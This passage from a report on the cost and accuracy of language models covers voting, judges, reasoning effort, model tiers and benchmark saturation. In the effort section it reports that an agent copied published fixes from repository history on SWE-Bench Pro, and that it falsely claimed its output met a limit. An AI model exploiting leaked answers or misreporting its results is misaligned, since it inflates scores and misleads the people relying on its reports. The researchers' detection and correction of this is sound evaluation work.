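| Llama 3.2 3B, vote over 4 | 80% | $0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, single attempt | 84% | $0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, vote over 8 | 84% | $0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, vote over 16 | 83% | $0.46 |

The paper gives the cost of 16 samples, and the table's costs for votes with fewer samples are proportional to it. The cost of GPT-4o-mini is calculated from the reported 43% saving with four samples.

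On these figures, the vote over four is a reasonable choice for someone willing to lose four points of accuracy to save 43%. The vote over eight is better than the vote over 16, which cost twice as much and was slightly less accurate. GPT-4o-mini in turn appears better than the vote over eight, since it was as accurate and cost slightly less. The small model was therefore competitive only at accuracies below GPT-4o-mini's.

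The saving depends on which graphics card ran the experiment. Sixteen samples took 16.5 seconds, and the published cost works out to $0.10 an hour, the rate Gravara and colleagues give for an RTX A4000. But they list the RTX 4090 for this experiment, at $0.40 an hour. If the experiment ran on that card, the vote over four cost about $0.46 per 1,000 questions, more than twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. The gain from voting is uncertain too. Elsewhere in the paper, the same small model solves 78% of GSM8K problems without a vote, only two points less than with the vote over four.

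*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With its hidden reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 15.5% of 400 puzzles with a single model call. Moghe and Chin then had it propose patterns, write programs to apply them, and test the programs on the example pairs. With two guesses allowed per puzzle, this raised the score to 57.5% at a cost of $0.25 per puzzle. A version that looked for new patterns when its programs failed reached 67.25% at $0.62 per puzzle.

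The puzzles are well suited to extra computation because their example pairs provide a free and accurate check. In the simpler version, choosing programs by their results on the pairs achieved about 95% of what a perfect selector could have. The experiment is strong evidence that the method complements an upgrade, but it can't show that the method replaces one, because Moghe and Chin ran no larger model under the same conditions. They cite systems built on more expensive models that scored 77.1% for about $2.56 per puzzle and 79.6% for $8.42. Those systems were more accurate than the DeepSeek system but also more expensive, so they wouldn't beat it on both measures, and Moghe and Chin offer the figures only as context.

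### SELF-POT: five low-cost models against Claude Opus 5.5

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. The models' output prices ranged from about $0.62 per million tokens for GPT-OSS to $3.20 for GLM-5, compared with $20 for Opus. The 350 tasks were 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 competitive programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated phone and computer apps, and 30 tasks in a command-line terminal. They fixed the set of tasks before running any of the methods and did not select tasks because extra computation had helped on them. This avoids the selection bias of the sketching study's 19 hard problems.

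For mathematics and programming, they compared four inference methods:

- **Single attempt.** Each model works at high reasoning effort, with up to 131,072 output tokens.
- **Two answers with a free selector.** The selector is a vote in mathematics. In programming, it picks the program that passes more of the examples printed in the problem statement.
- **Three answers with a judge.** The same model reads all three answers and picks one.
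- **Revision.** The model criticises its answer and, if it finds a fault, rewrites it. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next could do this, because the other models could not take in a full-length answer and critique at once.

Opus always answered once. The next table compares it with Flash, the most accurate of the five in every domain, and shows Flash's best result with any extra-computation method.

| Tasks | Opus, single attempt | Flash, single attempt | Flash, best with extra computation |
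|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 57 at $0.103 | 46 at $0.051 | 52 at $0.176 |
| Programming (100) | 93 at $0.028 | 99 at $0.013 | 99 at $0.027 |
| Workflows (160) | 148 at $0.097 | 78 at $0.020 | 82 at $0.020 |
| Terminal (30) | 13 at $1.93 | 3 at $0.31 | 3 at $0.36 |

Each configuration ran only once on each task, so the study doesn't measure how much scores vary between runs. This matters little for the large gaps in workflows, but more for differences of a few problems, such as the four additional workflows that Flash completed with extra computation.

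### Mathematics

Opus's output price is almost 17 times Flash's, but one attempt by Opus cost only twice as much as one by Flash because Flash used far more tokens. Ignoring the small cost of input, the charges correspond to about 42,000 output tokens per problem for Flash and 5,000 for Opus. The break-even rule therefore allows only two attempts by Flash, which is too few for a vote to help.

DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, so Yang and colleagues calculated the costs at both rates:

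| Configuration | Solved out of 60 | Cost at peak price | Cost at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, single attempt | 46 | $0.051 | $0.026 |
| Flash, revision | 48 | $0.096 | $0.048 |
| Flash, vote over three | 50 | $0.144 | $0.072 |
| Flash, three answers with a judge | 52 | $0.176 | $0.088 |
| Opus, single attempt | 57 | $0.103 | $0.103 |

At the peak price, Opus dominates both the vote and the judge. It does not dominate revision, which costs 7% less than Opus but solves nine fewer problems. At the off-peak price, which is half the peak price, Opus dominates none of the three. Flash with a judge costs 15% less than Opus and solves five fewer problems. That may suit someone who can wait for off-peak hours and tolerate the errors, but a random mix of single attempts by Flash and Opus would solve more problems for the same money.

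Even with a perfect selector, Flash would not have matched Opus. At least one of Flash's three answers was correct on 54 problems, three fewer than Opus solved. The judge already found a correct answer on 52 of the 54. The study tried no more than three answers per problem. Larger votes might be more accurate, but a fourth answer would have brought the cost of a free vote to about $0.096 at half price, and a fifth would have made it more expensive than Opus.

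The judge gave a modest benefit that differed between models, raising accuracy for four of the five. The average gain was 4.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). Qwen3-Next had a correct answer among its three on 38 problems, but its judge chose a correct one on only 30, compared with 31 solved in a single attempt. Across all the saved sets of three answers, judging gave 185 correct results and voting gave 182, a difference well within chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

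A low price per token does not guarantee better value. GLM-5's output price is about a sixth of Opus's, but a single attempt cost $0.175 and it solved only 39 problems. Opus was cheaper and more accurate, even before counting the cost of any extra computation for GLM-5.

### Programming

Flash solved 99 of the 100 programming problems in a single attempt, at less than half the cost of Opus. Extra computation could therefore have helped it solve at most one more problem.

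GPT-OSS at first appeared to be a small model that beat a larger one with extra computation. With two programs and the free selector, it solved 97 problems, four more than Opus, although it cost almost twice as much. But six of the seven programs that Opus got wrong had failed only because they used numpy, a common Python library for numerical work that the grading system lacked. Once Yang and colleagues installed it, all six passed and Opus's score rose to 99. They kept 93 as the official score because Opus could have tested its programs in the same system before submitting them but had not. GPT-OSS's lead depended on the missing library, so it is weak evidence about which model programs better.

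Several of the low-cost models gained from extra computation. Choosing between two programs raised GLM-5 from 66 to 81 problems solved, Qwen3-Next from 76 to 82, GPT-OSS from 91 to 97 and MiniMax from 87 to 91. Across all five models, the method gained 31 correct results and lost none. Yet a single attempt by Flash dominated all of these configurations. Two programs by GLM-5 cost $0.212, about 16 times as much as one by Flash. For anyone free to change models, switching to Flash was better than sampling more from the others.

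### How failure handling changed the result

Writing three programs and asking the model to judge them made the results worse. The five models solved 419 of their 500 problems with single attempts and 376 with the judge, a drop of 8.6 percentage points. Most of the drop came from how the system handled failed judgments.

The judge had to end its reply by naming one of the three programs. If it didn't, the system submitted nothing, even when one of the programs was correct. In 81 cases, at least one program was correct but the system got no credit. The judge made no valid choice in 64 of these cases and picked a wrong or empty program in the other 17.

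Yang and colleagues then applied other rules to the saved programs without generating anything new. The simplest rule submitted the first non-empty program whenever the judge made no usable choice. This raised the total from 376 to 437, turning the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6 at the same cost.

Results were better still without the judge. Choosing the program that passed the most examples from the problem statement, and the earliest one in a tie, raised the total to 453, 6.8 points above single attempts.

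| Model | Single attempt | Judge | Judge with fallback | Public examples | Cost per problem with public examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 | $0.039 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 75 | 76 | 82 | $0.057 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 55 | 78 | 87 | $0.306 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 69 | 94 | 94 | $0.071 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 81 | 90 | 91 | $0.117 |
| All five | 419 | 376 | 437 | 453 | |

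The models had produced at least one correct program in 457 of the 500 cases, so selection by examples converted 99% of them, compared with 82% for the original judge. It also cost 12% to 49% less, depending on the model. (These costs leave out the computer time for running the examples, which took about 14 minutes in total.)

Besides preventing empty submissions, the examples helped select correct programs. In 98 cases, a model had written both correct and incorrect programs, so the choice mattered. The judge led to a correct submission in 61 of these cases, the fallback raised this to 78, and the examples raised it to 94. Asking the judge to break ties between programs that passed the same number of examples lowered the total to 452.

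Every rule worked on the same saved programs, so luck in generating them can't explain the differences between the rules' results. But Yang and colleagues analysed these rules after the main experiment and added part of the fallback after looking at the failures, so the exact gains may not carry over to new problems. Each judge was also the model that had written the programs. The study didn't test a learned verifier, such as a reward model, so it can't show whether one would be worth its cost.

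The repairs did not change which model was the better choice. Even with the best rule, each low-cost model cost at least three times as much as a single attempt by Flash, and none solved more problems. But the repairs do show that when extra sampling reportedly fails, the surrounding software may be the cause. If a test submits nothing when the judge fails, its results reflect that error handling as well as the method.

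### Workflows and terminal tasks

In the workflows, a model acts in simulated apps. Some actions, such as sending a message, can't simply be undone, so the user can't run the task three times and keep the best result. Yang and colleagues therefore had each model draft several plans, choose one and carry it out once. For revision, the model reviewed its progress after every two steps.

Neither method brought Flash near Opus. Choosing between two plans raised Flash from 78 completed workflows to 82, and choosing among four raised it to 81, while Opus completed 148. The gain from two plans is doubtful because Flash completed 34 workflows it had failed in the single attempt but failed 30 it had completed. Reviewing its own progress reduced Flash's score to 55. On the terminal tasks, planning left Flash at three out of 30, against 13 for Opus, and reviewing reduced it to zero.

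The results for GPT-OSS and MiniMax provide almost no evidence about planning. With two plans, GPT-OSS failed to complete a required stage on 117 of the 160 workflows and MiniMax on 159, often because they did not produce a plan or a choice in the required format. MiniMax's cost was as low as $0.001 per workflow only because its runs stopped almost at once.

Flash remained undominated on both kinds of task because it cost only about a fifth as much as Opus per workflow and a sixth as much per terminal task. Someone who can detect and tolerate many failures might reasonably use it. The study doesn't show what Flash could achieve with as much money as Opus, because even its most expensive configuration cost less than a third as much per workflow. Using the difference for complete new attempts would require an environment that the user can reset and a way to recognise success. DeepSeek had both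 in the SWE-bench comparison, where each attempt started from a fresh copy of the software and the benchmark's tests identified the successful fixes.

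## Is it better to raise a model's reasoning effort?

Raising reasoning effort is often worth the cost, up to a point. Going from low to high usually makes a model more accurate, and on some tasks a small model at high effort is both more accurate and cheaper than a larger one at low effort. The last step up to the highest setting can multiply the cost and add almost no accuracy. Unlike sampling, raising effort doesn't require a selector to choose among answers, because the model still gives only one.

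### What the setting changes

In a single call, higher effort mostly means more hidden reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) analysed 151 benchmark runs and found that hidden reasoning made up 94.7% of the cost in the median run that used it. According to *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the effort level does not set a fixed budget, and a Claude model at low effort still reasons about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level.

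In an agent, effort also changes what the model does. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that at higher effort Claude reads more files, runs more checks and works through more steps before it returns to the user. Each step is another call that rereads the history. If an agent starts with I tokens of input and every call adds g tokens to the history, n calls process this much input in total:

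total input = n × I + g × n(n − 1)/2

With an initial input of I = 5,000 tokens and growth of g = 1,000 tokens per call, 15 calls process 180,000 input tokens and 30 calls process 585,000. Doubling the number of calls more than triples the input, though caching makes the repeated part cheaper. With GPT-5.6 models, the history can also include hidden reasoning from earlier turns, which OpenAI lets the models reread by default.

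Effort levels with the same name are not comparable between models. Developers create the levels in different ways, such as cutting reasoning off at a limit or penalising long answers during training. Anthropic warns that a given level on Sonnet 5.5 doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. The default level also varies, with Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 set to medium and most other Claude models set to high.

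### How much accuracy does it add?

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurements. It covers eight models at every effort level each one offered, except "max" on the OpenAI and Anthropic models, which was left out because of its price. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (science questions), need a single call per problem. The other two test agents on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

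The table gives their results for the cheapest and the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 tiers, which are called Luna, Terra and Sol.

| Model and benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, AIME | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Luna, GPQA | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
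| Sol, AIME | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Sol, GPQA | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |

Luna's accuracy rose with each increase in reasoning effort, and on Terminal-Bench it was still rising at the highest setting. Sol had little room to improve on AIME beyond low effort. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed.

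Sun and colleagues emphasize such losses, which occurred for every model on Terminal-Bench between its lowest and highest levels. But they ran each agent task only once per level, to save money, and they acknowledge that luck can produce the same pattern. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at both levels, it will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort 16% of the time. Eight losses against five gains is well within chance. They also checked another benchmark, DeepSWE, which has four runs per task at each level, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Some losses remained, at rates they describe as comparable to chance. So Sol's last step on Terminal-Bench produced no visible improvement, but the evidence doesn't establish that extra effort makes a model worse at particular tasks.

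Wani and colleagues measured the top steps on other models. They divide the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which the tokens grew. Working backwards from their scores gives the approximate growth in tokens:

| Model and benchmark | Step in effort | Change in accuracy | Tokens multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | medium to extra-high | +2.3 points | 2.3 |
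| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | medium to extra-high | +1.5 points | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | medium to extra-high | −0.5 points | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | high to extra-high | +0.3 points | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA | high to max | −1.7 points | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | high to max | +2.4 points | 1.6 |

The two declines are small (1.7 points on GPQA is about three of 198 questions), so they are weak evidence for the "overthinking" that Wani and colleagues suggest. But the table as a whole is good evidence that the top steps in reasoning effort add little accuracy for the tokens they use.

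The comparison of task types is more useful for deciding when to turn reasoning on. Reasoning was most worthwhile in competition mathematics, and it was also worthwhile in coding and following complicated instructions. It brought little benefit on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, probably because thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The same limit appears in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 questions that require careful inspection of an image. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to extra-high multiplied the cost per question by almost 100, while accuracy rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two correct answers to nine. Claude Fable 5's accuracy didn't improve with a 31-fold increase in spending. The models failed to pick out the right details in the image, and more reasoning did little to correct this.

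An earlier study of agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al.), found that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The abstract's claim that effort reduced accuracy in most runs is overstated, because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, about half the comparisons would go each way, so the result suggests a small average effect and not a harmful one. The test covered only four models from 2025, and "high" on the three Claude models meant just 4,096 tokens of reasoning, far less than current models use at that level.

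### What does it cost?

To separate wasted from useful spending, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On these, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were much smaller. From low to extra-high, Sol's cost rose by a factor of 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and about 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, its average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, with the input charge alone rising from $0.17 to $0.60, and calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

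These figures show how much users overpay on easy tasks. They can't show that high effort isn't worth the money overall, because the comparison leaves out every task that only the higher levels solved. They do suggest that models set to high effort don't reliably stop early on easy tasks. However, OpenAI and Hallie both describe their companies' models as adapting in this way, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the token counts of two open-weight GPT-OSS models barely changed with effort on simple reasoning questions. Perhaps adaptation works better on short questions than in agentic tasks, where there is always something more to check.

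Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money either. On agent tasks that Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and the total cost was 4.58 times as high as at low effort. Input cost rose from $0.0021 at low effort to $0.0258 with reasoning off, far more than the saving on reasoning tokens.

Higher effort can even be cheaper than lower effort. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports results on a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to discover. With the standard software, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at max for $26,098. Max was both the cheapest and the most accurate of all the effort levels, probably because better planning saved moves and the model rereads the history at each move. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra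 scored 98.0% at low effort and 99.9% at high, so there was little accuracy left to gain from raising effort.

When Sun and colleagues counted the user's waiting time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, the cost of Sol's extra-high runs rose from $1.24 to $4.62. This assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, so the higher figure is closer to an upper limit for someone who can leave the agent running.

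### How much of the gain came from finding the answer?

The SWE-Bench Pro tasks come from real projects whose maintainers have since fixed the bugs. In the original test environment, a project's version history could contain the published fix. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high, because it searches the repository more thoroughly at higher effort.

Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. At extra-high effort, Sol's score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models, each at its highest effort level, scored 11 to 30 percentage points lower than before.

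The correction reduced the benefit of effort more than it reduced the scores. Sol had gained 16 points between low and extra-high effort, but after the correction it scored 59.1% at both. Averaged over the eight models, the gain from the lowest reasoning level to the highest shrank from about 26 points to about 8. The 8-point figure is rough, since there were only 44 tasks and one run per level, and blocking the internet may have prevented some legitimate research along with the copying. Still, most of the apparent gain from effort in this benchmark seems to have come from access to the solution, which a developer with a new bug wouldn't have.

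Models also checked their work more at higher effort, but there was little sign that the checks changed results. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps per task at its lowest reasoning level and 12.3 at its highest on tasks it passed at both levels. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. In one case, Sol reported at extra-high effort that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's test. Sol passed the same task at low effort. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents which verified their work were more likely to succeed, but that is a correlation, and an agent that has nearly finished a task has more to verify.

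### Starting low and escalating

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is to run every task at the lowest reasoning level and repeat it at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. The average cost is roughly:

cost of escalation = cost at low + (share failed at low × cost at high)

If low effort costs a fifth as much as high effort and solves 60% of tasks, trying low first and escalating the failures costs 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 times as much as always using high. If low effort costs half as much and solves 40%, escalation costs 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 times as much, so it is cheaper to start with high effort.

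They calculated the results from their existing runs. Escalation solved at least as many problems as the highest effort level alone for every model on every benchmark. The median cost saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, escalation raised Sol from 73 tasks to 78 and cut its cost by 17.4%, but it made four of the eight models more expensive, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88% more.

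The accuracy result follows from the design. With a perfect check, escalation keeps every low-effort success and adds the high-effort ones, so it can't do worse than high effort alone. But a perfect check is hard to get. On GPQA, determining whether a multiple-choice answer is right requires most of the information the user wanted from the model. Real tests pass some wrong answers, which are then never retried at high effort. Suppose low effort solves 60% of tasks, and high effort solves 95% of those and half of the rest, for 77% in all. Escalation with a perfect check solves 80%. If the check accepts a quarter of wrong answers, escalation solves only 75%, which is worse than using high effort from the start.

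Escalation also allows two attempts, while fixed high effort allows one. To account for this, Sun and colleagues compared three policies that each allow one retry after a failure, using the DeepSWE runs on 113 long programming tasks. The costs are averages per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high, then extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% at $0.03 | 57.1% at $0.31 | 70.6% at $0.43 |
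| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% at $0.61 | 64.6% at $1.69 | 72.0% at $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% at $1.69 | 76.8% at $3.80 | 79.9% at $6.04 |

Two attempts at extra-high effort solved more than escalation did for all three models, so part of escalation's advantage on the other benchmarks came from the second attempt. Escalation is still attractive for Sol, where it scores three points lower but costs 37% less. It makes less sense for Luna, because the first attempt, at low effort, almost never succeeds.

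Without a check, the user would have to predict which tasks need more effort. Sun and colleagues asked the models to choose their own effort level after reading the task description, but this did not consistently beat assigning levels at random.

### More effort or a larger model?

In the DeepSWE table, the small model Luna, with two attempts at extra-high effort, solved 70.6% of tasks for $0.43. The large model Sol, with two attempts at low effort, solved 59.6% for $1.69. Luna at this setting was also more accurate and cheaper than Terra's first two policies. Extra computation replaced an upgrade here, which sampling failed to do for Gemini Flash-Lite. This result depends on the tests that trigger the retry and on the price gap between the tiers. A user who needs more than about 72% still has to pay for Sol.

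Moon gives figures for mathematics, with each model at its default effort on the 30 AIME 2026 problems:

| Model and effort | Correct | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high by default | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high on request | 139 of 150 | $0.080 | $0.087 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 |

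Both Sonnet rows use the same effort level, since Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default. Their costs still differ by 15%, so small cost differences may not mean much. Moon always sent the request with explicit effort first, so the order of the calls may have contributed to the gap.

Terra costs less per correct answer than Fable, but that average doesn't show the price of the extra correct answers gained by upgrading. Moving from Terra to Fable adds 19 cents per problem and yields two more correct answers in 30 problems, or about $2.89 for each additional correct answer. Whether that is worth paying depends on the user.

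Raising the effort on a cheaper model appears to be a better way to get most of those answers. Sun and colleagues measured 96.7% accuracy for Luna at extra-high effort on the same 30 problems. They spent $4.90 on all of Luna's AIME runs, including 300 attempts at that level, so those attempts cost at most 1.6 cents each on average. Luna at extra-high was probably more accurate than Terra at medium, and it was also cheaper if OpenAI's prices did not change between the two studies. Fable solved all 30 problems but cost at least 13 times as much per problem as Luna, and 30 problems are too few to show that Fable is more accurate.

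More effort does not always let a smaller model match a larger one. On Terminal-Bench, Luna solved 70.8% of tasks at extra-high effort, while Sol solved 76.4% at low effort. As a rule of thumb, Hallie suggests raising effort if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and switching to a larger model if it had everything it needed, clearly tried and still got it wrong. Hallie adds that a larger model can cost less on a hard task because it needs fewer steps, but illustrates this with invented curves, not measurements. The results on images and knowledge questions fit the rule, since extra reasoning helped least where the model lacked the information or the ability to use it.

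Raising a large model's effort can also be an efficient way to move up the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines several benchmarks into one index, found that every effort level of GPT-6 Astra lay on its frontier of index score against cost per task. At max effort, Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place and cost $3.26 per task, while Fable cost $7.63.

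## Why do expensive models sometimes fall off the frontier?

An expensive model falls off the frontier when a cheaper model is at least as accurate, so one good cheap model can push many expensive ones off it. If a cheap model solves 98 of 100 problems, at most two more expensive models can be on the frontier, with scores of 99 and 100, however many are tested. Expensive models often fall off when a test is so easy that the models score about the same. They also fall off when a higher tier is no better at the task, or when a new cheap model catches up with an old expensive one.

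### Tests that nearly every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

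An index near 1 means that the test can't distinguish between the top five models. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more often saturated than newer ones.

Saturation can push expensive models off the frontier, as it did in *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026), which gave 50 models 100 multiple-choice questions on actuarial knowledge (the mathematics of insurance and pensions). Four models scored 98%, but the cost of running the whole test ranged from about 9 cents to over $1.50 among them, so the cheapest dominates the other three. The fifth-best model scored 97%, which gives a saturation index of about 0.98. Schmidt had tried to avoid saturation by keeping only the harder half of a pool of 200 questions.

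Medical exam questions show a similar pattern. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) recorded what twelve models cost on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks. The table shows the four models on the frontier and three of the eight off it.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | $0.05 | yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.0% | $0.16 | yes |
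| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.8% | $0.27 | yes |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 88.3% | $1.92 | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.8% | $2.47 | no |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.9% | $2.89 | no |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | $6.51 | no |

DeepSeek V4 Flash came within 1.5 points of the best model at a seventh of its price, and it dominated six of the other eleven models. V4 Pro, the next tier up, answered the same number of questions correctly at nine times the cost of Flash. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, was the most expensive model, though it ran through a different provider from most of the others.

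Only about half of the questions could affect the ranking. All twelve models answered 47% of them correctly, and none correctly answered another 3.5%. Many in the second group may have no right answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check the 107 answer keys in that group, and it judged 65 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Paying more for a model doesn't help on questions that every model solves or on questions with faulty keys. The programming problems in SELF-POT also left little room for a more expensive model to do better, since a cheap DeepSeek model solved 99 of 100.

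### Higher tiers that are no better at the task

A higher tier does not always score higher. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, tested three tiers from each of three families on 370 business documents, such as invoices and tax forms. Each model received a document and a schema, which is a list of fields to fill in, and had one call to return the values. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of returned values that are right) with recall R (the share of expected values that the model found):

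F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | F1 | Cents per page | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 79.6 | 0.17 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.9 | 0.21 | no |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 85.2 | 0.72 | yes |
| Claude Haiku | 29.9 | 0.80 | no |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8 | 1.00 | no |
| Claude Sonnet | 31.5 | 2.40 | no |
| Gemini Pro | 78.2 | 3.83 | no |
| Claude Opus | 30.1 | 4.89 | no |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7 | 6.86 | yes |

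Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each cost less than a cent per page, and at least one of them dominates each of the six models off the frontier. Only the GPT family improved with every tier, and its top model cost almost ten times as much as the tier below for 3.5 more points. Gemini's score stayed between 78 and 80 across its tiers, while its cost per page rose more than twentyfold.

The best specialised product in the study scored 95.6, so saturation can't explain why expensive models fall off the frontier. A better explanation for at least some of the low scores is that the models failed to process some documents. A document scores zero if the system rejects it or returns nothing usable. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed on 43 of the 370 documents, nearly all because of limits on size or schema. Excluding failed documents would raise its average from 79.8 to about 90, and that of GPT-5.4 Nano, which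 failed on only four, to about 76. This comparison somewhat favours Gemini, because the documents it missed had unusually large schemas. But if the same limits apply to every Gemini tier, paying for a larger model would not prevent these failures.

Rejections are also the most likely reason for Claude's scores near 30. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 87.1 on the same documents with Opus 4.8, even though it failed on 34 of them. An agent can write scripts and check its work, so it should do better than a single call, but those advantages probably wouldn't add 57 points if the model couldn't read the documents. If Opus scored about 90 on the documents it completed in a single call, an average of 30 would mean that it completed only a third of them. Three models of such different sizes are also unlikely to read equally badly, whereas a shared limit on schemas would affect them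 all alike.

The rejections may also make Claude's costs look too low, because a request rejected without a response isn't billed. If two thirds of the documents cost nothing, each page that Opus processed cost about 15 cents instead of 4.89. The table is a fair guide for someone who would send these schemas through the same interface, but poor evidence of how well Claude reads documents. A user could split the large schemas into smaller ones and test again.

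Including specialised products changes the frontier again. LlamaExtract's middle tier scored 89.5 at 3.1 cents per page, which would push GPT-5.5 off the frontier. Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, so a buyer should repeat the comparison before relying on it.

The order of tiers can also reverse between tasks for reasons other than rejected inputs. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) tested three Gemini models on 37 language tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.3 at deciding whether two texts match, such as two versions of one question, while Flash-Lite scored 83.7 and Pro 83.2. Pro scored highest at retrieval, or finding the right document for a query, with 64.5 against 52.3 for Flash and 49.0 for Flash-Lite. Running all the tasks cost $154 with Pro, $56 with Flash and $7 with Flash-Lite, so a buyer who only needs to match texts would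 pay 22 times as much for Pro as for Flash-Lite and get a slightly lower score. In the earlier coding example, Flash matched Pro on the 19 hard HumanEval+ problems for a quarter of the price.

The same study includes embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. One of them, Octen-8B, cost $0.11 and scored 77.2 overall, against 77.6 for Pro. That 0.4-point lead keeps Pro on the overall frontier, but it is well within noise. Pro's lead at retrieval is larger, at 8.5 points.

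### Newer models at lower prices

A model can also fall off the frontier because other models reach the same accuracy at a lower price, even if its own accuracy and price stay the same. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used benchmark results and archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, six months is enough for an equally accurate model to become available at between a third and a half of the original model's price.

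Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run each benchmark, so their estimate accounts for newer models' longer reasoning. It covers the models that were on the frontier at each date. Across all models, the cost of a given level of performance fell little more than half as fast. They attribute a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. New models therefore tend to join the frontier at its expensive end, then fall off when cheaper models match their accuracy, unless the provider cuts the price.

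Small models often catch up with the large models of an earlier generation. In *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, August 2025), GPT-5-mini at low effort answered 92.7% of 260 questions on eye medicine correctly, the same share as OpenAI's older o1 at high effort.

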